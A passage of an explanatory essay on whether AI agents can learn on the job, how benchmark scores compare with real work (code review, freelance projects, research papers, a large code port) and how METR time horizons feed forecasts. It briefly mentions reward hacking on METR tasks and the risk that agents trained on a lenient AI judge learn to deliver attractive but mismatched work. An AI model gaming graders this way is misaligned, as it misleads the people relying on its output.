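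A small example shows why the approximation needs constant updating. Suppose the right answer to some question alternates between 10 and 20, changing every hundred days, and an agent has room for only one number. If it stores 15 permanently, it is wrong by 5 every day, or by a total of 500 over a hundred days, and no other fixed number does better over the full cycle. If it stores yesterday's answer instead, it is wrong by 10 once every hundred days. An agent with room for both numbers and the pattern of changes could stop learning, so the argument depends on the world being too large for an agent to store in this way.

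*To Retain or to Adapt?* (2026) describes this kind of learning as tracking rather than memorising. For simple mathematical models, it derives a trade-off between adapting to a new task and retaining earlier knowledge. Making the agent bigger may not remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger!* treats the agent as part of its environment and therefore constrained whatever its capacity. Sutton gave a simpler reason in a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper: the world contains other people, whose minds are as complex as one's own.

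By this reasoning, no collection of training environments can be complete. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) proposes two properties for a simulator as difficult as the real world. Increasing an agent's capacity should never bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any fixed size should never stop learning. An office environment where a good agent reaches 100% and has nothing left to learn has neither property. But the hypothesis doesn't require the agent to store its updates in its parameters. In the example of the changing answer, the agent could keep its number on a notepad instead.

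Sutton makes a related case against synthetic data, which is training material generated by models. In The Next Web's *A Turing Award winner says the industry’s fix for running out of data...*, he argues that nobody can synthesise data for other people's minds, and that any simulation of the physical world covers only a microscopic part of it. Someone also has to decide what to generate, so progress again depends on human judgement. The Next Web points out that the objection is weakest in mathematics and code, where answers can be checked. A similar distinction applies to digital environments, because a copied spreadsheet program can follow the same rules as the original, while a simulated manager is only a guess about how a person would behave.

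### Oak Lab and its cure for forgetting

In 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, an AGI start-up, to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The Indian Express reports that they want algorithms that learn in real time without storing or replaying data. Their long-term goal is an agent with a trillion parameters that learns and plans on 20 watts, about as much power as a human brain uses.

Such an agent would have to avoid catastrophic forgetting. A network uses the same parameters for many skills, so a change that improves one can ruin another. Ordinary training limits the damage by mixing examples of everything, which is impossible for an agent that keeps no old examples. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. This algorithm resets a few of a network's least useful units to random values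 during training, so that some capacity is always available for new material. Curing forgetting would be a further step, because the algorithm mainly addresses a different problem, in which networks gradually lose the ability to learn anything new.

Oak Lab is also changing how far each parameter moves in response to an error. The standard method spreads the correction across all parameters, including those that respond only to noise. The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack to build his own AI* describes the lab's alternative, NetworkIDBD, which learns to give credit only to signals that predict something. Roughly, a parameter gets larger steps when its corrections keep pointing the same way and smaller steps when they cancel out. In the lab's own tests, the algorithm learned a real pattern that the standard method failed to pick out from the noise. *The Oak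 Architecture*, Sutton's design for a complete agent, gives every parameter its own learned step size and keeps every component learning. The published tests are still far from demonstrating an agent that can do office tasks such as processing an expense claim.

Sutton supports learning from experience and co-wrote the case for an "era of experience", but he objects to how AI companies train language agents. Patel's *Richard Sutton* presents him as regarding language models as a dead end. In a follow-up, *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel reconstructs Sutton's objection that people supply the environments and choose the skills, and that the model stops learning at deployment, when it uses most of its computing. Patel thinks language models could still be a starting point, as human games were for DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. AlphaGo became superhuman, although AlphaZero, which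 began without human games, was better.

### Frozen skills and empty windows

Some critics hold that a collection of frozen skills, however large, is not general intelligence, because having a skill includes being able to adapt it. AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, is one illustration. It imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years, by one estimate. Someone who played 16 hours a day from birth to age 35 would have about 23 years of practice, so people learn the game over 2,500 times as fast.

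Slow learning matters because opponents adapt. AlphaStar could beat a professional in a five-game match, but players who face a frozen agent repeatedly can find weaknesses that it can't correct. Office work also changes, for example when a company rewrites its expenses policy. On this argument, more training data can't make up for slow learning, because many situations change before anyone could collect thousands of examples.

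The comparison with AlphaStar exaggerates the gap for language agents, because they start with far more general knowledge. For example, Astra could finish most levels of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than people. But playing them left no lasting change in its parameters.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who worked on its Universe project, takes a milder position. In Patel's October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, he said the remaining problems were solvable but would take about a decade, an estimate based on intuition from his 15 years in AI. He noted that a model starts every session from the same point, with an empty context window. He suggested that people also build up a kind of context during the day, but that the brain distils some of it into lasting changes during sleep. A language model could do something similar by reviewing what had happened, generating practice material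 and training a small set of extra parameters for each user.

Karpathy saw an obstacle to training models on their own reflections. If someone asks a model ten times to reflect on the same book chapter, each answer looks reasonable, but all ten are similar. A model that keeps training on such narrow material gets worse. Karpathy also thought that models rely too much on what they have memorised. When he was writing nanochat, a small ChatGPT clone, coding models kept trying to insert a standard component that he had deliberately replaced with his own. He would prefer a "cognitive core" that keeps the methods of thinking and looks up most facts.

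That complaint concerns the coding models of 2025, and later models may handle unusual code better. Greater capability would not necessarily make up for the lack of a stage like sleep, because a more capable model could still begin each session with an empty context window.

Karpathy doesn't share Sutton's ideal of a system that learns everything from scratch. He pointed out that a newborn zebra can run within minutes because evolution has already given it much of that ability. He considers pre-training a crude but practical substitute for evolution.

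### Learning within the context window

The context window is the text that a model can take into account at once. The model stores values for each token it reads and uses them to process later tokens. If a user mentions early on that the hotel limit is now €200, the model can apply the new limit hours later without any change to its parameters. It keeps what it has learned only while that text remains in the window. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) calls "in-context learning" a misnomer because nothing in the system changes permanently. Karpathy thought the process might still resemble training, because researchers have found signs that models solve regression problems in context using something like the usual training procedure.

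Amodei describes this as a somewhat weaker and shorter-term version of learning on the job. He said a million tokens could represent days or weeks of human reading. They would cover less of an agent's work, since Ord guessed that a software task of an hour and a half already takes a million tokens. At that rate, six months of work, or about 1,000 hours, would take about 670 million tokens.

Storage is a large part of the cost. By Patel's figure, a version of the open model Llama 3 needs 320 kilobytes per token, or 320 gigabytes for a million tokens and over 200 terabytes for the six months. Newer designs can store less, and a harness can condense old material at the risk of losing details. Users also report that models use very long contexts less well. Amodei attributes this partly to training models on shorter contexts than they later handle, and considers longer windows an engineering problem.

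Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 in 2026 depended on keeping its earlier reasoning available. In an *OSWorld 2.0* test the same year, however, an agent kept following old purchasing rules after a chat message had changed them.

### Written memory

An agent can also write notes to a file, which the harness loads in a later session. The notes last as long as someone keeps the file, people can read and correct them, and other copies of the agent can use them. Storing them takes almost no resources, but rereading them uses tokens, and the agent has to judge what to record and when to look it up. *Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace changes to the parameters for most practical purposes, although it describes its own training method as an untested sketch.

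Patel suggested to Karpathy that RL could extend over several sessions, so that agents would learn to save information that helps them later. Karpathy was not convinced. One difficulty is that training would then have to use the final score to reward or penalise choices spread over even more tokens.

ARC-AGI-3 gives a rough measure of how much notes can preserve. When Astra could carry over only its own notes, its score was what an agent would get by completing every level with about 26% more actions than people take. By that standard, the notes preserved a good deal, but only within a small, closed game.

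Notes about office work can mislead an agent for much longer. After handling Marta's hotel exception, an agent might wrongly record that managers approve rooms above €180 and repeat the mistake in every later claim. Some knowledge is also hard to write down, such as what a macrophage looks like on one laboratory's slides.

### Retraining on experience from use

A developer can collect records from many copies of an agent, score them, train the next version on the useful ones and release it. The new learning then persists in the model's parameters and reaches every user. Patel credits the researcher Beren Millidge with suggesting that specialised agents might work in many different jobs and periodically return what they had learned to a shared model.

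Retraining takes a lot of experience. GLM 4.6 gained about 11 points on new Corecraft tasks after 16,000 attempts at simulated customer support. A clerk who handled 20 cases a day would need more than three years to see that many, while a thousand copies of an agent could handle them in a day. Retraining is therefore better suited to knowledge that many workplaces share than to the habits of one laboratory. Live work also gives an agent only one attempt at each case, whereas the training method GRPO compares several attempts at the same task. To train on a live case, the developer would have to rebuild it as an environment or use another method.

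Forgetting may be manageable on a small scale. Xi and colleagues' small model lost little of its first skill when it trained in a second environment, but this result may not hold for a commercial model learning from thousands of jobs.

Training a model on its own output carries another risk. The Next Web cites a 2024 study by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues in which doing this repeatedly made models worse. It also cites work by Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and co-authors, who found no such damage when synthetic data accumulated alongside human data instead of replacing it. Records of real work have the further advantage of containing customers' replies and other consequences that the model did not invent.

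A reader replying to Patel's essay argued that a large group of agents could manage this process by noticing a missing skill, building environments for it and training the next model. Even if the model needed 1,000 times as much experience as a person, many copies could gather it quickly. The reader acknowledged that this wouldn't work for learning to win a war, since nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Patel expects diminishing returns even in ordinary work, because the first thousand AI consultants would learn many more new things than the next thousand.

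### Learned update rules

In ordinary retraining, developers choose the rule that turns experience into changes in the model. Training could instead produce the rule itself. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent's internal state, M, which may include memories, a world model and parameters. After each step, the state changes according to

M₍ₜ₊₁₎ = L(Mₜ, aₜ, oₜ₊₁, yₜ),

where a is the action, o the next observation, y the feedback signal and L the learning rule. One way to train L would be to place an agent in a series of unfamiliar environments, let it update its state as it worked, and reward it for how well it did after some time in each. A rule that only stored the answers for one program would fail in the next. If this worked, varied environments would be the means of producing an agent that learns on the job, contrary to the first half of Patel's dilemma.

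Patel suggests giving a model a tool to fine-tune itself and using RL to reward it for teaching itself well. If the model learns by changing its parameters, an unwanted change may be hard to find and reverse, whereas notes can be erased. The RL training would also be expensive, because each attempt would include a whole period of learning. After release, the developer would have to keep testing the agent, because its behaviour could change with use.

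The evidence for this approach is weaker than for the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues propose it in a position paper, and Oak Lab's tests of learned step sizes do not involve a general agent. Patel reports hearing from researchers that simply fine-tuning a model on everything it observes works poorly. *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that updating parameters during use usually causes catastrophic forgetting or allows only very small changes.

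### Which kind of generality is at stake

Reading (b) requires agents to learn unfamiliar things as people do, so the objection defeats it if agents can't retain what they learn. An agent could master any new program within an hour and still fall short if it had to relearn the program the next day. Written memory would solve part of this problem, for knowledge that the agent can record and later use.

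Reading (a), about doing most computer work, is less vulnerable to this objection. Companies can retrain agents when common software changes and supply local knowledge in documents. Patel thinks no predefined set of skills can automate even a single job. This seems too strong for work whose local rules fit in a file, but it may be right for his video editors. The objection would defeat reading (a) only if most computer work resembled video editing in this respect.

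The objection doesn't rule out reading (c), about automating AI research, either. Patel finds it implausible that automated researchers without a child's ability to learn could discover what people have sought for decades. The reader who replied to his essay thought they would only have to speed up the usual research. If continual learning were 5 to 15 years away at the current pace, agents that did nearly all the coding and helped analyse experiments might reduce this to one to three years. That roughly fivefold acceleration would be hard to achieve if researchers still spent most of their time waiting for experiments. Still, Patel thinks that if language models reach AGI first, the systems they build next will almost certainly follow Sutton's vision.

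## Agent scores compared with results in real work

Test scores are an imperfect guide to what agents now deliver for an employer, because in a test the agent is given the necessary files and a stated goal, and the result is scored automatically. At work, a manager who asks an agent to sort out the Lisbon claim may forget to mention an exception agreed by email, and may not have decided what the outcome should be. Someone then has to spend time checking the work, which may follow every written rule and still leave problems for the next person.

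### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark made from 500 real issues, such as bug reports, in open-source software projects. An agent proposes a change to the code, and the grader runs a set of tests on it. In a real project, maintainers read each proposed change, called a pull request, and may ask for revisions even if the tests pass.

Four maintainers from three of these projects reviewed 296 pull requests written by five AI models, mixed with 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers did not know which came from AI. They approved only 68% of the human-written changes, so the study divided the agents' approval rates by 68% to adjust for the maintainers' inconsistency. An agent with a 34% approval rate would then count as reaching 50% of the human level. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have accepted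 only about half of the AI-written pull requests that passed the tests, and the agents' approval rate averaged 24 percentage points below their test score.

Some of the rejected changes were merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. But the agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually revise their work after comments, and better instructions might have prevented many of the complaints about style. The models also dated from 2024 and 2025. The result is therefore evidence that test pass rates overstate how much of the agents' code is ready to use, but weaker evidence that agents can't write acceptable code.

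Like other graders, tests can also reject valid work. OpenAI points out that open-source issues often come out of long exchanges between people, so the written description, the accepted code and the tests don't always match. In a small check, however, the maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 issues and found a valid change for only one of them.

### Freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested agents on work that clients had paid freelancers to do. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark describes 240 projects in 23 fields, representing over 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000, or about 25 hours and $600 per project. One client wanted a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's, and the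 automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the agent's work at least as good.

The best agent scored 2.5% in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest results, from July 2026: Claude Fable 5 scored 15.8%, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3%, and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5. These models came before Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

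Better models don't account for all of the sixfold increase in less than a year. The newer agents also had better harnesses, up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out ($150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the others).

Checking this work takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on earlier models, but it scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9% instead of 6.3%. In one project, a client wanted a redesigned bathroom as a 3D model with realistic pictures. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator and a crude, untextured 3D model. To notice the mismatch, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right program, and operating such programs is among agents' weakest skills. Developers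 who trained agents on this judge's verdicts would risk rewarding attractive pictures that don't match the work delivered.

Agents did no worse on projects that took people longer. An agent may take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but the agents still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a musician can do quickly. Time horizons, which measure agents by how long the tasks they can complete take people, describe performance on coding tasks much better than on these projects.

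The automation rate can overstate or understate what AI can do in real work. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that a high score wouldn't imply that AI could take over a whole profession, because the projects are too well defined and self-contained. A freelancer also has to find clients, work out what they want and cope when they change their minds. But a draft that a professional could finish in an hour earns no credit. Even a second professional probably wouldn't score 100%, since evaluators would sometimes prefer the first one's work.

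### Research questions without a known answer

Reading (c), that agents will automate AI research, depends on work that nobody has written a grader for. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on such work. They gave it the central question of an unpublished paper, then asked the paper's authors to review its answer as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't look up the findings, and the reviewers had spent months on the same question.

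They did this with two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model has changed in character. Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, rented GPUs and web access for each question.

The agents did all the engineering, although nine of the eleven researchers the team surveyed beforehand had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. But the authors rejected both papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6.

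The agents started with reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own, but abandoned them after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few ways of detecting the change, failed, and argued that no such method could work. Its reviewer called this conclusion "a huge leap". An AI reviewer built into the setup kept rejecting the drafts, often for the same reasons the authors later gave. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again, and both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

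Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness. The agent found better data but made most of the same mistakes. It also made the opposite budgeting mistake, spending the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the submissions. Some of the study's designers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, and they say this could have affected their choices. The agents had no way to report failure without writing a paper. But the scores were far below acceptance, and a lack of resources is unlikely to explain them, because Opus 4.8 left part of its budgets unspent.

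Developers could use an AI reviewer like this one as a grader for RL, which might remedy the problem. However, both papers were bad, so a program that rejected everything would have done equally well, and the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would recognise a good paper.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how agents work alongside the company's researchers. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". It defines this as a system that does well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in its research organisation were working the equivalent of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour.

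Agents' success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of what the agents wrote, and people still chose the research priorities. Similarly, the agents in the two rejected papers could run experiments but not decide which were worth running.

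The intervention figure is hard to interpret without a comparison. A human intern also asks questions during a day's work, and an intervention may be anything from a brief clarification to a rescue of the project. OpenAI used an AI system to classify which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. The company warns that overall research progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because computing and the work that is hardest to automate will increasingly limit it. This warning matters for forecasts that assume AI will speed up its own development.

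### More code, but fewer extra releases

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed each month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month before the announcement and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

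AI was probably responsible for only part of this increase. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI tools with the change among coworkers over the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. They also used two methods that compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted AI. These gave average gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these two methods underestimate a benefit that grows with use.

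The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Adopting AI raised a developer's output by about 12% at first, and most of the gain came with continued use. Gains averaged 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories the estimate was 12%, which could be due to chance. Newer repositories use more modern technology, which may explain the difference. Older code may also depend more on decisions that nobody wrote down.

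The extra code created more work for reviewers. The number of pull requests tripled, but the number of people reviewing them grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers did much of the reviewing that people no longer did. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, so quality did not suddenly collapse, but this measure can miss code that is hard to maintain. The company was also an unusually favourable place for AI, with no limits on tool spending.

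*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, received no review, and that AI agents wrote most of the reviews that did occur. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds to review AI-generated code than human-written code.

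Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work all the way to finished software. They used data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted AI with a similar developer from a year earlier. The table gives the estimated output of developers who had adopted three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone:

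| Stage of the work | Output relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Saved sets of changes (commits) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits therefore rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor replacement for the human effort that follows it. A simplified version with two equally weighted inputs is

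Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where Y is finished output, A is code and H is the human effort spent reviewing and releasing it. All three start at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, Y rises by about 24%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

The number of new apps in the largest app stores has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release has not. The extra apps may be poor, or good ones may take time to find an audience. The study could not establish which explanation is right, and it doesn't cover the software that companies write for their own use.

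### Half a million lines in eleven days

Agents have also completed a very large project whose result is in everyday use. Bun is a program for running and building JavaScript software, downloaded more than 22 million times a month. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, its creator, Sumner (2026), describes using agents to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Many of Bun's bugs had come from managing memory by hand, as Zig requires, and Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes.

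Sumner spent about three hours working out with Claude how patterns in one language should map to the other. He tested the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting the rest. Up to 64 agents then worked at once. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others looked for mistakes, and another fixed them. Within minutes, agents were undoing one another's work, so Sumner had the instructions changed. The first complete draft didn't run, and the agents had to fix about 16,000 compiler errors before they could start on the tests.

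The newsletter writer Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the rewrite cost $165,000 at public prices, about one year's base salary for an engineer at a mid-tier American company. Sumner thinks that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed a year to do it without AI, and that his team would never have attempted it. He has a conflict of interest, because he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude. But the Rust version was in real use by 19 July. The programmer Willison (2026) had found it running inside Claude Code on what he took to be millions of devices, although Bun had not yet included it in a regular release.

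Several conditions made the job suitable for agents. The old program defined what the new one should do, so nobody had to decide what users wanted. Bun's tests contain about a million checks and are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they worked on both versions. The compiler also caught many mistakes immediately. Sumner, who had written the first version of Bun, spent most of the 11 days monitoring the agents and correcting the process. Gergely thinks that repeating this would take a motivated expert, an extremely thorough set of tests and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work.

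The port closely resembles the replication tasks that Barnett and colleagues proposed for training. It supports the prediction that agents can become very good at such work. The port was also far larger, at roughly three engineer-years, than either of the rejected research projects, so size alone can't explain why the agents failed at research.

### Why scores and results differ

Agents may lack the necessary ability, organisations may be slow to learn how to use them, or people may be unable to check and use everything agents produce. The distinction matters for reading (a), about doing most computer work, because if slow adoption is the main obstacle, today's models could eventually do much more work without improving.

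The freelance and research tests are strong evidence that limited ability was part of the problem, because most of the agents' work was not good enough even with no reluctant employers or overworked reviewers holding them back. It is less clear whether the models lacked a general ability or many specific skills, such as operating 3D software. Transfer tests that leave whole fields out of training would help answer this. If each field improves only with its own training, companies may have to improve agents one field at a time.

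The software company's developers made their gains over many months of use, which fits the idea that people learn the tools slowly. But the models also improved during those months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. A made-up release date in August 2025, a month without a new model, appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases. A company could separate the effects by keeping randomly chosen teams on an old model for a year. If those teams' output kept rising as fast as everyone else's, experience with the tools would be the better explanation.

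The small rise in releases is the best evidence for a human bottleneck. But people review agents' code partly because they can't trust it, so a shortage of reviewers is also a sign of the agents' limits. A company could test this by releasing a random selection of low-risk changes without human review and tracking faults and repair costs for a year. More releases without more faults would show that the reviews had been an unnecessary delay, while a rise in faults would show that reviewers had been making up for weaknesses in the agents' work.

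Even perfect agents might not increase the use of new apps if people already have the apps they want. Researchers could better measure the agents' value in an organisation with a long backlog of customer requests. They could track how long customers wait for each request to be finished, how many hours staff spend on it, including checks and repairs, and how often customers send the work back.

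## How forecasters use agent progress as evidence

Hardly any organisation publishes figures on how much finished work agents add, so forecasters mostly start from test results. They most often use METR's time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, a trend that is easy to extrapolate.

Forecasters draw two inferences from agent progress. The direct inference is that an agent that can do longer tasks is closer to doing whole jobs, as in reading (a). The indirect inference is that agents that code well will speed up AI research, as in reading (c), and that this research will supply whatever agents still lack. The direct inference works only if METR's tasks represent computer work in general, while the indirect one needs them to represent only AI research.

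### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* bases the length of each task on how long it takes human professionals. METR hires people who work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of relevant experience on average, and asks them to finish each task as quickly as they can. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that took one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses expert estimates. An agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and reviewers check the results for reward hacking.

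METR next fits a logistic curve to the agent's results, which one can write as

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^β).

Here p(t) is the predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, T₅₀ is the 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Claude Opus 4.5's horizons on METR's original tasks, 289 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, imply a β of about 0.58. Success falls slowly enough at this β that the model would still have a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task.

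A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not how long an agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A two-hour horizon means an even chance of success on average across two-hour tasks, not on each one. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and varied on the rest. The human times come from METR's testers, who start each task without any background, much like new hires or freelancers. An employee who already knew the project might need much less than two hours for a "two-hour" task.

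### How fast the horizon is growing

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists METR's estimates of the length of tasks that successive models could do: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023), 40 minutes for o1 (December 2024), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). In May 2026, METR added an estimate of "at least 16 hours" for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that METR's tasks could not give reliable measurements above that level.

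Estimates of how fast these values double vary with the data and period used. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* gave a doubling time of about seven months since 2019. A dashboard by Poleg that follows METR's later data gives about 188 days for the whole period and 129 days since 2023. METR's January 2026 fits gave 196 days since 2019 but only 89 days since 2024. Someone who thinks the recent models are the better guide will therefore expect growth more than twice as fast as someone who uses the whole series.

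Some of the apparent acceleration came from a change in the tasks. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. These revisions made the trend steeper, although no model had changed. In March, METR (2026) also corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, equivalent to five or six weeks of progress at a four-month doubling time.

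The shortage of hard tasks was a bigger problem. METR (2026) noted in a February progress report that its original tasks had mostly taken people eight hours or less. *How to game the METR plot* counts only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered for the leading models of its time, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a model's horizon considerably. Most of the 14 were cybersecurity contests and machine-learning jobs, which AI companies train their models to do anyway. METR's 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon ran from about 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, growing from the low end to the high end would take more than a year. Lee concluded in April that nobody could tell whether the acceleration of the preceding months was real or a statistical artefact.

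METR published a new version of the chart in November 2026, in a post whose title summarises the difficulty, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The new task set includes much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report in The Information that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Growth from 16 hours in April to 40 hours in September would mean a doubling in just under four months, which is close to that rate. This only weakly confirms it, because the 16 hours was a lower bound and METR has since changed the tasks.

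### How long until month-long tasks

A working month is about 167 hours. If the horizon is now T₀ and doubles every D months, it reaches a month after

D × log₂(167 / T₀)

months. From 16 hours, this takes about 3.4 doublings. Claude Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was much shorter, at about 3.1 hours, and a month is about 5.7 doublings away from that.

| Doubling time | From 16 hours at 50% success | From 3.1 hours at 80% success |
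|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 10 months | 17 months |
| Four months | 13 to 14 months | 23 months |
| 196 days | 22 months | 37 months |

Counting from April 2026, agents would complete half of month-long software tasks between early 2027 and early 2028, and 80% of them between autumn 2027 and spring 2029. The required success rate affects the date about as much as the choice of trend does, and an employer who wanted 99% would have to wait longer. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

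The calculation doesn't account for the kind of work done in the month. METR counts a task as long only if nobody could easily split it into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as one-hour tasks, and a month of separate expense claims counts as a series of short tasks. An agent might take over a job made up of short tasks long before its horizon reached a month. An agent with a month-long horizon in software could also still be poor at a job that depends on knowing the customers.

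The arithmetic also assumes that the trend continues well beyond the tasks it was measured on. Growth could slow if each doubling needs far more computing, or speed up if agents improve the research that produces their successors. METR found in 2025 that an exponential fitted its data much better than a straight line or a faster-than-exponential curve. But a curve that eventually levels off looks almost the same as an exponential in its early stages, so METR couldn't tell from that data where growth might level off.

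### What longer software tasks show about other work

Many readers of METR's first study thought it confirmed that AGI would arrive within five years. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* defined AGI as AI able to replace most workers, or at least most remote workers, and argued in 2025 that the study revealed little about it. METR also warns against the broader reading. It found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

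If every field improves at the same rate, a field with shorter horizons trails by a fixed amount of time. At a four-month doubling time, the delay is 13 months if its horizons are ten times shorter and 27 months if they are a hundred times shorter. Operating ordinary desktop software seems to be well behind. On *OSWorld 2.0*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed less than a quarter of the tasks that take a person under 45 minutes, so their 50% horizon must have been below 45 minutes. Opus 4.6, a slightly older model, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, which is at least 16 times longer and corresponds to a delay of at least 16 months.

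Epoch AI looked for a recent acceleration in AI progress on several measures and found it on three, which focus on programming and mathematics. AI companies have targeted both fields, which suit reinforcement learning. Epoch AI cautions that progress in other fields may not have sped up in the same way.

Witkin goes further in *Against the METR graph*, arguing that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. METR's tasks are scored automatically, rarely penalize mistakes and involve no other people or agents. He also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people drawn from its own circle. This second objection matters less for forecasts. If the people timed were all, say, half as fast as typical professionals, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same and forecast dates would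 shift by only a few months. Unrealistic tasks would distort forecasts more if agents improved faster on them than on real ones. METR agrees that agents did worse on its messier tasks and that their results fell substantially when people judged the work as a whole.

METR's November update included some tasks that call for judgement. In one, models designed a new test for AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, but that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements are hard to reconcile unless the bar was lower than usefulness. Either way, models had improved but were still not good at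 designing tests. They also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

### A check against work inside AI companies

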